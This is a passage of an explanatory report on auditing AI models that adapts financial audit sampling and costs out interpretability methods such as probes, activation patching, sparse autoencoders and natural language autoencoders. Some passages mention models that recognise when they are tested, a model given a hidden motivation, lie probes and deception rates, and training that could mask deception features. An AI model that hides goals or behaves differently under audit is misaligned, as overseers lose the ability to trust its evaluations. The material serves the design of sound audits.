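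The zero-fault calculation works for dollars too. If the invoices behind all 59 dollars are correct, the auditor can be 95% confident that less than 5% of the account, or $50,000, is in overstated invoices. An invoice can't be overstated by more than its recorded amount, so the auditor can be equally confident that the total overstatement is below $50,000.

The method can't find items the company left out, because an unrecorded invoice has no dollars in the ledger. To find omissions, the auditor has to sample from a source that would include them, such as shipping documents when looking for unrecorded sales. METR did the same at OpenAI by tracing messages back to transcripts, because sampling the transcripts could not have revealed missing ones.

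### Giving credit for other evidence

A sample is rarely an auditor's only evidence, and auditors use the audit risk model to decide how much the sample has to contribute:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk.

Audit risk is the chance that a material error exists and the auditor misses it. Inherent risk is how prone the accounts are to such an error before any controls. Control risk is the chance that the company's controls fail to prevent or correct the error, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's work then fails to find it. AS 2315 splits detection risk into one part for the sample and another for the auditor's other tests, such as checking whether this year's figures fit last year's.

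The first three columns below show the risks under the PCAOB's model when inherent risk is at its maximum and the target audit risk is 5%. The last column shows the result of the zero-fault formula for a tolerable misstatement of 5% of the account.

| Control risk | Risk that other tests miss the error | Allowable risk for the sample | Dollars to draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 5% | 59 |
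| 100% | 50% | 10% | 45 |
| 50% | 50% | 20% | 32 |
| 50% | 30% | 33% | 22 |

An auditor who trusts the company's controls and the other tests can thus cut the sample by almost two-thirds. But the auditor chooses those percentages by judgement, and the PCAOB offers the model as a planning aid rather than a complete formula. For an AI developer, control risk would be the chance that its own testing and safeguards fail to deal with a dangerous fault. An auditor who has no evidence about those safeguards should set control risk at 100% and take the full sample.

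Multiplication also understates the risk if the checks tend to miss the same faults. For example, a model that detects when it is being tested might pass the developer's tests and the auditor's for the same reason. In the last row of the table, the three chances of missing an error are 50%, 30% and 33%. If the checks fail together as often as possible, the audit risk is 30%, not the 5% that multiplication gives.

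### What audit firms do in practice

The standards let auditors choose the confidence level and the tolerable deviation rate, and firms choose different ones. For *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies* (2015), Christensen, Elder and Glover surveyed the sampling experts at six large accounting firms. When testing controls, the firms typically planned for no deviations. Most used 90% or 95% confidence and tolerable rates between 5% and 10%, which gives samples of 22 to 59 items. One firm went as low as 60% confidence with a tolerable rate of 10%, for which nine items without a deviation would be enough.

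For tests of amounts, confidence levels ranged from 30% to 96%, depending on how much other evidence the auditor had. Most samples had 10 to 100 items, and monetary-unit sampling was the most common statistical method.

The firms were evenly split between statistical and non-statistical sampling for controls. Five of the six allowed haphazard selection, in which the auditor picks items without a system and tries not to favour any. Only one of those five required a larger sample to compensate when testing controls. Christensen and colleagues note that a spreadsheet can easily draw a random sample, and that auditors may struggle to avoid bias when they pick items themselves. An AI auditor has even less reason to use haphazard selection, since the transcripts and components are already on a computer.

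Accounting firms now apply these habits to algorithms. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to commission an independent audit every year. The rules for these audits require auditors to justify their sample size and method. *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) compared the first reports and found large differences. EY gave its sample sizes. KPMG mostly sampled at random and took more items where it saw more risk, while Deloitte referred to mathematical models without naming them.

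EY's method is clearest in its 2025 audit of the Google Play app store, published by Google (2025). When EY relied on the company's controls and had evidence from several sources, it tested about 10% of a control's occurrences, or at most 25 if there were more than 250. When it relied on a single control or only on its own direct tests, it increased the sample, for example to 60, or did additional work.

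If all 25 items are clean, the auditor can claim with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below about 11%, because a rate of 11.3% (1 − 0.05^(1/25)) would produce 25 clean items only 5% of the time. If the true rate were 5%, an auditor would still see 25 clean items 28% of the time. Under the audit risk model, an auditor can accept this 28% sampling risk and keep the overall risk to 5% if there is at most an 18% chance that a material fault exists and gets past every other check. The reader of the report has to take that 18% on trust, however. EY rates its risks only as low, moderate or high.

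EY's treatment of faults raises the risk further. If EY found one fault in 25 items and judged it random, it tested at least 15 more. Suppose an auditor accepts a system after either 25 clean items or one fault in 25 followed by 15 clean items. When the true fault rate is 11.3%, that auditor wrongly accepts 7.6% of the time, compared with 5% under a rule that requires 25 clean items, because a system can still pass after one fault in the first 25. If EY judged the fault systematic, it recorded non-compliance without testing more, so the result could depend on how it classified a single fault.

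These audits can still produce unfavourable results. EY gave Google Play a qualified opinion because it found material non-compliance with some requirements. But EY gave no assurance on the design, operation or monitoring of the platform's algorithms. It also often measured compliance against benchmarks that Google had written, because EY's professional standards don't allow auditors to invent their own, although EY could judge Google's benchmarks inadequate.

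*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) argues that such methods are better suited to accounting and IT systems, where a control that works today will probably work tomorrow, than to algorithms that respond to each user. It also warns against relying on what a platform reports about itself. In one study it cites, TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented. Such explanations would mislead an auditor about how the algorithm works, however many the auditor sampled.

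Their objection about change over time applies less to a language model with fixed weights. If the developer has not replaced the model, an auditor can run it on the same input again next month. However, the inputs people send it will change, and the fault rate will change with them.

### Who has to prove what

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur describe an AI audit as a hypothesis test. They write the requirement as a function *g* of the system *f*, and the system complies if g(f) ≤ 0. For a tolerable fault rate of 5%, *g* would be the true fault rate minus 0.05. The auditor starts from a presumption, the null hypothesis, and rejects it only if the evidence would be unlikely if it were true. Cen and Alur compare this to a legal presumption, which places the burden of proof on whoever wants to overturn it.

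If the auditor presumes compliance, the auditor has to prove a violation. If the auditor presumes non-compliance, the developer has to prove that the system complies. With 59 random items, a tolerable rate of 5% and a 5% risk of error, the same evidence leads to different results:

| Faults in 59 items | If the auditor presumes compliance | If the auditor presumes non-compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Passes | Passes |
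| 1 to 6 | Passes | Fails |
| 7 or more | Fails | Fails |

If an auditor presumes that a system complies, six faults in a sample of 60 (10%) are not enough to overturn that presumption. A system whose true fault rate is 10%, twice the tolerable rate, would pass 62% of the time.

The presumption also affects how much a developer wants to share. Cen and Alur point out that if the auditor has to prove a violation, the developer gains by disclosing as little as possible, since a small sample can rarely prove anything. A developer that has to prove compliance has a reason to provide evidence, and in this example it could not pass with fewer than 59 items. Financial auditors who cap the risk of incorrect acceptance in effect presume non-compliance, since the accounts pass only if the evidence supports them.

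Cen and Alur's main example is New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. They criticise the law because it calls for "statistically significant" results without stating which presumption to test. A test can reject a presumption but never confirm it, so if the auditor presumes that a tool is fair and it is, more data can't make its fairness statistically significant.

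They also caution that an auditor who tests many properties will make more mistakes overall. Suppose a developer must prove 20 separate properties, and the system's true fault rate is exactly at the limit for every one. If the auditor tests each property on an independent sample, with a 5% risk of wrongly passing it, there is a 64% chance that at least one will wrongly pass. If the auditor reuses the same data for new tests, the risk for each test may exceed 5%.

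### Where the comparison with accounts fails

Monetary-unit sampling works because the ledger gives every invoice a value, which limits how much the invoice can be overstated. Model components have no such value. An auditor could rank attention heads by the size of their weights or their average effect on the output, but a head that scores low on both might still contribute to harmful behaviour on rare inputs. The auditor can sample in proportion to an uncertain score and correct for the unequal chances of selection, but the score does not limit the harm an unexamined head could cause.

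Without values for the components, the auditor can only count them, and a count may be a poor measure of risk. If 59 attention heads chosen at random from the 16,128 in Llama 3.1 405B have no faults, the auditor can be 95% confident that less than 5% of all the heads are faulty, but about 800 could still be. If only one head is faulty, the sample has a 0.4% chance of including it. EY faced a milder version of this problem because it could not assign monetary amounts to the compliance records it sampled.

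Faults in a model may also depend on one another. The formula (1 − p)ⁿ still holds when faults occur in clusters, as long as the auditor draws each item independently, but it fails if the auditor draws whole clusters. Suppose an auditor picks ten scenarios at random and writes six prompts for each, and the model behaves the same way throughout a scenario. The 60 replies then count as only ten independent observations. If the model misbehaves in 5% of scenarios, the auditor has a 60% chance of seeing no faults, rather than the 5% chance the formula gives for 60 independent draws.

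An auditor who tests components one at a time can also miss dependence between them. If two heads can each produce a harmful behaviour without the other, disabling either one doesn't stop it, so the auditor would clear both. For a related case, in which only a combination of controls affects the risk, the PCAOB requires the auditor to test the combination as a single procedure. This works for a payment that needs two signatures, because the company can name the two signatories. An AI auditor usually doesn't know which heads work together, and the heads in Llama 3.1 405B form about 130 million pairs.

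The largest difference between auditing accounts and auditing a model may be how reliably the auditor can recognise a fault. The PCAOB's risk model assumes that non-sampling risk is negligible, and according to its standard, planning, supervision and sound practice can make it so. That is reasonable when the auditor can compare an invoice with a delivery note, but much less so when the test is a lie probe. If 5% of replies are lies and the probe catches only half of them, it will flag none of 59 random replies 22% of the time, even if it never flags an honest reply. An auditor who reports a 5% risk of error would be understating that risk by a factor of more than four.

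## What does each way of looking inside a model cost?

Methods for examining a model's internals differ by at least a factor of a million in the compute they use per item. An auditor with little compute can easily examine a sample of 59 items if each takes one forward pass, but may not be able to if each takes a million. Methods also differ in how much work they require before the first item, such as collecting labelled examples or training a second network. An auditor therefore needs to know how much work each method takes to set up and how much compute it uses per item.

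Some methods need backward passes as well as forward passes. A backward pass works back from the model's output to calculate how sensitive that output is to each activation. *Sparse Training of Neural Networks based on Multilevel Mirror Descent* (2026) counts a backward pass as two forward passes, a common convention that the figures below follow. Passes are comparable only if they cover similar amounts of text, since a pass over a 1,000-token transcript takes roughly fifty times as much arithmetic as one over a 20-token prompt.

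### Probes

Setting up a probe takes one forward pass per labelled example. Fitting a simple classifier to the activations adds almost no compute. Each new transcript then takes one more pass, or none if the developer kept the activations from when the model first processed the text. The largest demand is usually the time people spend writing and labelling examples.

Storing activations is manageable if the auditor needs only one layer. For Llama 3.1 405B, one layer's activations on 3,000 transcripts of 1,000 tokens take about 100 gigabytes, while all 126 layers take about 12 terabytes. Keeping them is worthwhile if anyone will need them again, because Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues calculated in *Gemma Scope* (2024) that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as regenerating them once.

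A probe needs only read access to activations. It can provide evidence that, on the kinds of text the auditor tested, the activations carry some information, such as whether a reply is a lie. Showing that the model uses that information requires changing the activations, which a probe doesn't do.

### Activation patching

Activation patching starts from pairs of prompts that differ in one respect. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which Michael and Jessica go to a bar and Michael gives someone a drink, so the next word should be "Jessica". In the matching prompt, Ashley gives the drink, and the next word is "Michael". The auditor runs the model on both prompts, then copies the activations of one component at a time from one run into the other. This patching takes one forward pass per component per pair.

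Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, scores the result by how much of the original behaviour the patch restores:

recovery = (patched score − corrupted score) / (clean score − corrupted score).

The clean prompt is the one that produces the behaviour, and the corrupted prompt is its altered partner. The score could be the model's preference for "Jessica" over "Michael". A recovery of 0 means that the patch restored nothing, and 1 means that it restored everything. If recovery is limited to that range, the number of random pairs needed to estimate its average to within ±ε, with a risk of error δ, is at most

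n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For ±0.05 at 95% confidence, that is 738 pairs. A round 1,000 pairs gives ±0.043 for one component.

GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is the usual test case. Each of its 12 layers has 12 attention heads and one MLP block, which processes each position in the text separately. That makes 156 components (144 heads and 12 MLP blocks). Each component can read the output of every earlier one, so there are far more connections than components. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) counts 32,491 connections, treating the three inputs to each head (query, key and value) as separate. Counted the same way, Llama 3.1 405B has 16,254 components and about 390 million connections. Its heads share keys and values in groups of sixteen, and counting each shared key and value once gives about 150 million connections.

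With 1,000 prompt pairs, the costs in forward-pass equivalents are:

| Task | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Patch every component | 156,000 | 16.3 million |
| Patch every connection | 32.5 million | 150 to 390 billion |
| Attribution patching, all components | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| AtP\*, all components | up to 30,000 | up to 258,000 |

The first two rows leave out 2,000 passes for the unpatched prompts. Each pass through Llama also takes more than 3,000 times as much arithmetic as a pass through GPT-2 small.

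Even so, patching every component of Llama may be feasible. As a rough rule, a forward pass takes two arithmetic operations per parameter per token. With 20-token prompts, on chips that each sustain 400 trillion operations a second, 16.3 million passes take about 180 GPU-hours. The model needs about a dozen such chips just to hold its weights, and with efficient software they would finish the job in about 15 hours. With 1,000-token transcripts, the job would take about a month. Patching every connection would take over a million GPU-hours even with the short prompts.

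Many newer models need less arithmetic per pass because they use only some of their weights on each token. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, an open-weight model from February 2026, uses 17 billion of its 397 billion parameters in each pass, according to SemiAnalysis, so a pass takes about one twenty-fourth as much arithmetic as one through Llama. But these models split each MLP block into many smaller "experts", which gives the auditor more components to examine.

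An auditor needs much more compute to look at a model in finer detail. Kramár and colleagues treat each neuron at each token position as a separate item, which gives 2.7 billion items for Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on a single prompt of 1,024 tokens. Studying a whole reply rather than one word also takes more compute. If the model has to write 500 tokens after each patch, patching every component of Llama on 1,000 pairs takes 8 billion passes. This is one reason researchers mostly study behaviours they can score from the next token.

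Patching supports the causal claim that changing a component changes a specific behaviour on a given type of input. To patch, the auditor needs permission to write activations as well as read them.

### Attribution patching

Attribution patching estimates the effect of every patch at once. The auditor runs both prompts forward and one of them backward. For each component, the estimate is the difference between its activations on the two prompts, multiplied by the output's sensitivity to that activation. Counting the backward pass as two forward passes, each pair of prompts takes as much compute as four forward passes, however many components the model has. The same passes can also estimate the effects of patching connections between components.

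The estimate is exact only if the output changes linearly with the patched quantity. In the toy network, whose output is 3h₁ + h₂, the output changes by 3 for each unit of h₁. On the input (2, 1), replacing h₁ = 3 with the 0 from the run on (0, 9) therefore lowers the output by 9, as estimated. The estimate fails for the quantity b − a inside h₂ = max(0, b − a). On the input (2, 1), b − a is −1, so h₂ is 0 and a small change leaves it at 0. The sensitivity and the estimated effect are therefore both zero, but replacing −1 with 9, the value from the other run, raises the output from 9 to 18.

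A similar error occurs in attention heads, because a head that already gives nearly all its attention to one position barely responds to small changes. Kramár and colleagues also found cases where a component's direct effect on the output nearly cancels its effect through later components, so a small error in either can hide a large total effect. Their improved method, AtP\*, recalculates the attention step exactly, which takes less compute than two extra forward passes per pair. It also repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking that layer's contribution to the gradient. These repeats account for most of the compute listed for AtP\* in the table above, though reusing intermediate results can roughly halve their number. Kramár and colleagues suggest leaving out the repeats when averaging over many prompt pairs, since cancellation tends to differ from pair to pair. The compute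 for attention heads then falls to about six equivalents per pair.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) traces most of the remaining error to how the rest of the network responds to a patch. A correction based on that response cut the error by up to 82% on Llama 3.1 8B. However, the correction as they define it treats one component at a time and needs at least one more backward pass for each, while patching the component directly takes one forward pass and gives the exact answer. Zhang and Wang estimate that integrated gradients, an older method that measures sensitivity at many points between the two activations, takes about 25 GPU-days per task on models of 8 billion parameters or more.

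Attribution patching requires gradients, so the auditor needs either the weights or a developer willing to run backward passes. On its own, it can only indicate which components probably matter most, and its main use is to pick candidates for direct patching.

### Automated circuit discovery

A circuit-discovery program takes a behaviour and a set of prompt pairs and returns the connections that seem to produce the behaviour. The original method starts with the whole network and tests connections one by one, removing those that barely affect the behaviour. On GPT-2 small with 1,000 pairs, this takes up to 32.5 million forward passes. Newer programs score every connection by attribution patching, which takes the equivalent of about 4,000 forward passes, and keep the highest-scoring ones. To check the result, the auditor replaces the activations outside the circuit and sees whether the behaviour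 persists. This takes one more forward pass per pair for each circuit tested.

The auditor must also choose settings, such as how to replace the removed activations and how large the circuit may be. Mahale found on GPT-2 small that different reasonable settings usually led to different conclusions, so one run isn't enough. Repeating the faster method with 20 settings would take about 80,000 equivalents, half as many as patching every component once. If the circuits agree, the auditor can claim that this subset of the network is enough to reproduce the behaviour on these prompts. In practice, the auditor needs the model's weights to do this.

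### Sparse autoencoders

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so its activation is hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations, *x*, as a combination of learned features:

features = σ(W₁x + b₁)
reconstruction = W₂ × features + b₂.

The function σ sets most features to zero. Training adjusts the weights W and offsets b so that the few nonzero features give a reconstruction close to *x*. Ideally, each feature stands for something recognisable, such as text in Chinese or an attempted fraud.

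For the 2024 Gemma Scope release, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained more than 400 SAEs on three Gemma 2 models, using 4 to 16 billion tokens for each SAE. They stored about 20 pebibytes of activations (one pebibyte is about 1.1 million gigabytes) and used over 20% of the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

Smaller sets of SAEs take much less compute. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) trained SAEs on every layer of seven models. One of these, Qwen3.5-27B, has 64 layers, and its SAEs have about 82,000 features per layer, or 5.2 million in all. Alibaba Cloud gives the training data as 0.5 billion tokens, which takes 500,000 forward passes of 1,000 tokens each. Training all 64 SAEs takes roughly six times as much arithmetic as those passes, which brings the total to about 3.5 million forward-pass equivalents. An auditor who studies only one layer needs far less compute.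 In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), training one SAE on a single H100 chip took about 3 hours with 300 million tokens and about 12 hours with 1.5 billion.

The features come without names. To label one, a program collects passages where the feature is strongly active and asks a language model what they have in common. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) used 40 passages of 32 tokens for each feature. One request per feature costs about $0.0002 with GPT-4o-mini and $0.003 with GPT-4o, according to *Semantic Regexes* (2025). An AI agent that tests and revises its labels costs 34 times as much as a single request to the same model, according to *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026). At those prices, labelling the features of Qwen3.5-27B would cost:

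| Labelling method | Per feature | 5.2 million features |
|---|---|---|
| One request, GPT-4o-mini | $0.0002 | about $1,000 |
| One request, GPT-4o | $0.003 | about $16,000 |
| Agent, GPT-4o-mini | $0.006 | about $31,000 |
| Agent, frontier model | under $0.125 | under $660,000 |

An auditor can avoid most of this cost by labelling only the features active on the inputs of interest. A thousand labels from the cheaper agent cost about $6.

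Once the SAEs exist, using them takes little compute. Reading the features at one layer of Qwen3.5-27B increases the compute for a forward pass by less than 2%, and reading them at all 64 layers roughly doubles it. At most 50 or 100 features per layer are active on any token, depending on the SAE version. With the 50-feature version, patching every active feature at one position takes at most 3,200 passes. Without patching, an auditor can use an SAE only to show that a certain pattern was active on a certain input.

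### Circuit tracing

Circuit tracing links features into an account of how the model reached one particular output. It relies on transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP block's output from its input. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) distinguishes per-layer transcoders, which each imitate one MLP block, from cross-layer transcoders, whose features also help predict the outputs of all later MLP blocks. With transcoders in place of the MLP blocks, a program can calculate how strongly each active feature contributed to later features and to the output.

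Per-layer transcoders take about as much compute to train as SAEs of the same size. Cross-layer transcoders can be far larger, because each layer needs a separate set of output weights for every layer it helps to predict. For a 64-layer model, that makes 2,080 sets instead of 64. A cross-layer transcoder as wide as the SAEs for Qwen3.5-27B would have about 900 billion weights, over thirty times as many as the model itself.

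Tracing a prompt takes roughly one backward pass for each feature in the resulting graph, so a graph of 1,000 features takes about 2,000 forward-pass equivalents. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that trained researchers must still interpret such graphs with care, and the same is true of SAE features. An auditor with a few days on site may run out of time for this work before running out of compute. Each graph also supports a claim about only one prompt, so a claim about a population of prompts requires many graphs.

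### Descriptions in words

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) replace numbered features with ordinary text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) start with two copies of the model they want to study. One learns to turn an activation into a short description, and the other to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction.

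For Gemma 3 27B, a preliminary stage was followed by the main training stage, which took 1.5 days on 16 H100 chips, or 576 GPU-hours. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so reading one activation at one position takes about 500 forward passes. Reading 59 random activations takes about as much compute as generating 59 replies of 500 tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to read every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

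They therefore read only fifty tokens per response when they measured whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspected that it was being tested. In one test, a blackmail scenario, the descriptions revealed this suspicion less often than the model's own words did, apparently because the responses ran to thousands of tokens and the model expressed it in only a small part of them. If the relevant activations are rare, a small random sample of positions will usually miss them.

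NLAs can still find things that other tools miss. In Anthropic's test on a model with a hidden motivation, an AI auditor with NLAs identified the motivation 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data, compared with less than 3% for an auditor with other tools. But NLA descriptions sometimes contain made-up details, so each one is best treated as a hypothesis to check by other means.

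Activation oracles, a related tool, answer a specific question about an activation, such as what language the text is in. A short answer takes fewer passes than a full description. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewordings of the question shifted their oracles' evaluation scores by up to 10% in either direction.

### What a developer can pay for once

The methods compare as follows, with costs in forward-pass equivalents unless the table gives another unit:

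| Method | Set-up | Cost per item | Access | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 1 per labelled example | 1 per transcript, or 0 with stored activations | Read activations | The activations carry this information |
| Activation patching | Writing prompt pairs | 1 per component per pair | Read and write activations | This component affects this behaviour |
| Attribution patching | Writing prompt pairs | About 4 per pair for all components | Gradients | These components probably matter most |
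| Circuit discovery | Writing prompt pairs | From 4 per pair to 1 per connection per pair | Weights | These parts are enough for the behaviour |
| SAE | Millions for all layers, plus labels | 1 to 2 per transcript | Read activations, in bulk for training | This pattern was active here |
| Circuit tracing | Training transcoders | About 2 per feature in the graph | Weights | These features led to this output |
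| NLA | Hundreds of GPU-hours | About 500 per activation | Read activations, plus altered copies of the model | A hypothesis to test |

SAEs, transcoders, NLAs, feature labels and stored activations are all reusable, so a developer can make them once and share them with every auditor. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) did this for the Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. It stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over a trillion parameters in total, well beyond any small auditor's budget. Auditors can't count on such releases, however. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the same team says it has deprioritised fundamental research on tools like SAEs.

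An auditor who uses the developer's tools depends on the developer's choices, including the data used to train those tools. When researchers hid a motivation in a model by training it on invented documents, an AI auditor could uncover the motivation with an SAE trained on the same documents, but failed with an SAE trained without them. The second SAE had apparently not learned a clear feature for the idea that connected the model's odd habits. The Qwen Team trained its SAEs on in-house data, so an outsider can't easily tell what they might miss. NLAs carry a similar risk. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues began training theirs on summaries written by another Claude model, and they acknowledge that this adds unknown biases.

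The tools may also have been made for the wrong version of the model. An auditor usually wants to examine the version that customers use, but six of the seven models in *Qwen-Scope* are base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants.

A more serious problem arises if the developer has used the same features in training. The Qwen Team penalised features for particular languages to stop its models from switching language mid-reply. That is a reasonable use, but if a developer did the same with features linked to deception, those features would be inactive whether the model had stopped deceiving or had come to represent deception in some other way. An auditor who relies on a developer's SAE should therefore ask whether the developer penalised its features during training.

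An auditor can train an SAE independently when the model's weights are public. For *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*, an individual user trained SAEs on all 64 layers of a newer model, using 110 million tokens of computer code for each layer. With a closed model, an auditor would need the developer to supply activations for hundreds of millions of tokens. Probes are much easier to keep independent, because the auditor can write the labelled examples in private and train the classifier from scratch with a few thousand forward passes.

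## How should the auditor choose which parts and inputs to examine?

Which parts and inputs the auditor should examine depends on the claim the auditor wants to make, because a random sample supports a claim only about the population it came from. Some ways of sampling that population give much more precise answers than others for the same amount of compute.

### What the claim covers

A claim about a model's internals covers a set of interventions as well as components and inputs. An intervention is a change the auditor makes to a component to test it. For example, to test whether any attention head in Llama 3.1 405B drives deception, the auditor might set each head's output to zero or patch it.

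The auditor can list every head, so the frame has no gaps and random draws are easy. Features are a little harder because an SAE's numbered list leaves out any feature the SAE failed to learn. Interventions are few, and an auditor usually picks one and limits the claim to it.

Nobody can list every realistic input to a language model. Llama 3.1's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens allows roughly 10¹⁰² different 20-token prompts, nearly all of them gibberish. The auditor therefore needs a substitute list, such as a log of customers' conversations, a published test set, or prompts that a language model writes to a specification. Each list defines a different population, so a result for one may not hold for another.

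The auditor also has to decide which quantity to estimate. Suppose two models each have 100 heads, and an auditor measures the effect of every head on 100 prompts. In the first model, one head has an effect of 1 on every prompt and the others have no effect. In the second, each head has an effect of 1 on a different prompt and no effect on the rest.

| Estimand | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
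| Average effect over all heads and prompts | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Share of heads that ever have an effect | 1% | 100% |
| Largest average effect of any head | 1 | 0.01 |

An auditor can estimate the average effect well from a random sample of head-and-prompt combinations. The share of heads that ever have an effect is much harder to estimate, because a head that shows no effect on a few prompts may still have one on others.

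### A rate belongs to the test that produced it

*ASSERT* (Fogliato, Palia and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a result can depend on the inputs. ASSERT is a Microsoft tool for auditing how AI systems behave. Its users write down what counts as a fault, the unit of analysis and how to produce the test cases, and these choices determine the population and the estimand.

In their main example, the researchers measured how often GPT-5.5 avoided deceiving the user in a conversation. They combined six kinds of deception with four kinds of situation, such as a user who states something false, and had Grok-4.3 write five scenarios for each combination. That made 120 scenarios. Grok-4.3 played the user for six turns in each, and GPT-5.5 judged the transcripts. The judge found 82% of them free of deception. The researchers then changed one choice at a time:

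| Change | Share judged free of deception |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Same scenarios, new conversations | 82% to 87% |
| GPT-5.5 plays the user | Above 90% |
| Opus 4.7 judges | 80% |
| Grok-4.3 judges | 95% |
| Judge flags any plausible evidence | About 80% |
| Judge flags only clear evidence | Above 90% |

A result of 82% from 120 independent transcripts has a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 88%, counting only sampling error. Switching either the simulated user to GPT-5.5 or the judge to Grok-4.3 moved the result outside that interval. With 12,000 transcripts, the margin of error would shrink to about 0.7 percentage points, but the estimate would still describe only conversations in which Grok-4.3 simulates the user and GPT-5.5 is the judge. As Fogliato and colleagues point out, a larger sample reduces only the uncertainty about the population that the test design created.

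Changing the simulated user changes the population of conversations, while changing the judge changes how the same conversations are measured. When used as the judge, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 each ranked itself first among three models. The scoring rule also matters, because a transcript fails if it breaks any one of up to ten criteria. Fogliato and colleagues give a formula for how the judge's mistakes affect the score if they are independent. With ten applicable criteria and a 2% false-alarm rate on each, a model that never deceived anyone would score 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. Nothing suggests that false alarms explain their result, but the score alone can't rule it out.

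An auditor can sometimes adjust a result so that it applies to another population. GPT-5.5 scored 77% when the user stated something false and 87% when the scenario held the model accountable, and the design weighted all four situations equally. If the auditor could learn from customers' logs how common each situation is in practice, they could reweight the four rates to match. Reweighting can't correct for situations that Grok-4.3 never wrote or wrote unrealistically. The same limits apply to a probe's firing rate or a head's average effect when a language model writes the prompts.

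### Why chance should make the selection

An auditor could choose a sample that resembles the population instead of drawing items at random. In the 1920s, the Italian statisticians Corrado Gini and Luigi Galvani had to preserve part of the 1921 census before officials destroyed the original sheets. They kept 29 of Italy's 214 districts, chosen so that their averages for characteristics such as the birth rate matched the national figures.

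The statistician Jerzy Neyman criticised this approach in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* (1934), which became the starting point of modern survey sampling. He showed that such a sample generally gives unbiased estimates of other quantities only if they have a straight-line relationship with the matched characteristics. He plotted average income against the birth rate for the Italian districts and found that the relationship was far from linear. He also pointed out that standard errors have no meaning without random selection. An AI auditor who picks prompts to match the average length, language and topic of customers' messages has the same problem, because whether a model lies may depend on something else.

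More recent methods can have the same weakness. In *Learning Sampling in Financial Statement Audits using Vector Quantised Autoencoder Neural Networks*, Schreyer, Sattarov and colleagues (2020) trained a network to summarise city payments, including 238,894 from Philadelphia, as 16 to 128 typical entries, which they propose as a representative audit sample. These entries could show an auditor what kinds of payment exist, but they provide no error rate. An unusual fraudulent payment is also unlikely to resemble a typical entry.

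Random selection also makes a result more convincing to others. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes someone who already knows which transactions are wrong and wants to convince a sceptic by revealing as few as possible. If this person chooses which transactions to reveal, the sceptic has to assume the worst about the rest, whereas random selection lets the sceptic calculate how likely the revealed results would be under any other total error. A developer that has already tested its model thoroughly is in much the same position, so there is good reason for the auditor to draw the sample.

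### Simple random samples

In a simple random sample, every set of *n* items is equally likely. If *S* is the standard deviation of the measurement across a population of *N* items, the standard error of the sample average is

√[(1 − n/N) × S²/n].

The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, and a 95% range extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. The factor 1 − n/N, called the finite population correction, matters only if the auditor examines a substantial share of the population. Testing 400 of Llama's 16,128 heads makes the standard error about 1% smaller than it would be for an unlimited population. Testing 64 of the 128 heads in one layer makes it 29% smaller.

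The correction also reduces the number of heads an auditor must test when hoping to find no faults. To be 95% confident that no more than 5% of the 128 heads in a layer are faulty, the auditor must test 44 heads and find no faults, compared with 59 for a very large population. The correction rarely helps with inputs, because there are too many of them. Testing every head in the model eliminates the sampling error from heads but does not reduce the sampling error from prompts.

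Most tests of internals sample heads and prompts together. The obvious design is to draw *h* heads and *p* prompts and test every head on every prompt. The variance, which is the square of the standard error, is then roughly

A²/h + B²/p + C²/(hp),

where *A* is the standard deviation between heads, *B* between prompts, and *C* between particular combinations of the two. Suppose these are 0.1, 0.05 and 0.2, and the auditor patches 40 heads on 100 prompt pairs. That takes 4,000 patched passes and 200 unpatched ones. The standard error is 0.017, and nearly all of it comes from having only 40 heads.

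Alternatively, the auditor could draw a new head and a new prompt pair for every test. Each test then takes three passes, so 4,200 passes allow 1,400 tests. The standard error falls to 0.006, a little over a third of its earlier value, for the same compute. However, most sampled heads get only one test, so the auditor learns the average effect of a head but not which heads have large effects.

### Dividing the population into groups

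Auditors often know something about the items before testing them. In stratified sampling, the auditor uses this knowledge to divide the population into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample from each. Cochran (1977), in *Sampling Techniques*, gives the estimate as the sum of the strata's sample averages, each multiplied by the stratum's share of the population, W_h. Ignoring the finite population correction, its variance is

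Σ W_h² S_h² / n_h,

where S_h is the standard deviation within stratum *h* and n_h is the number of items drawn from it. Differences between strata don't appear in the formula, so the estimate is most precise when the items within each stratum are alike.

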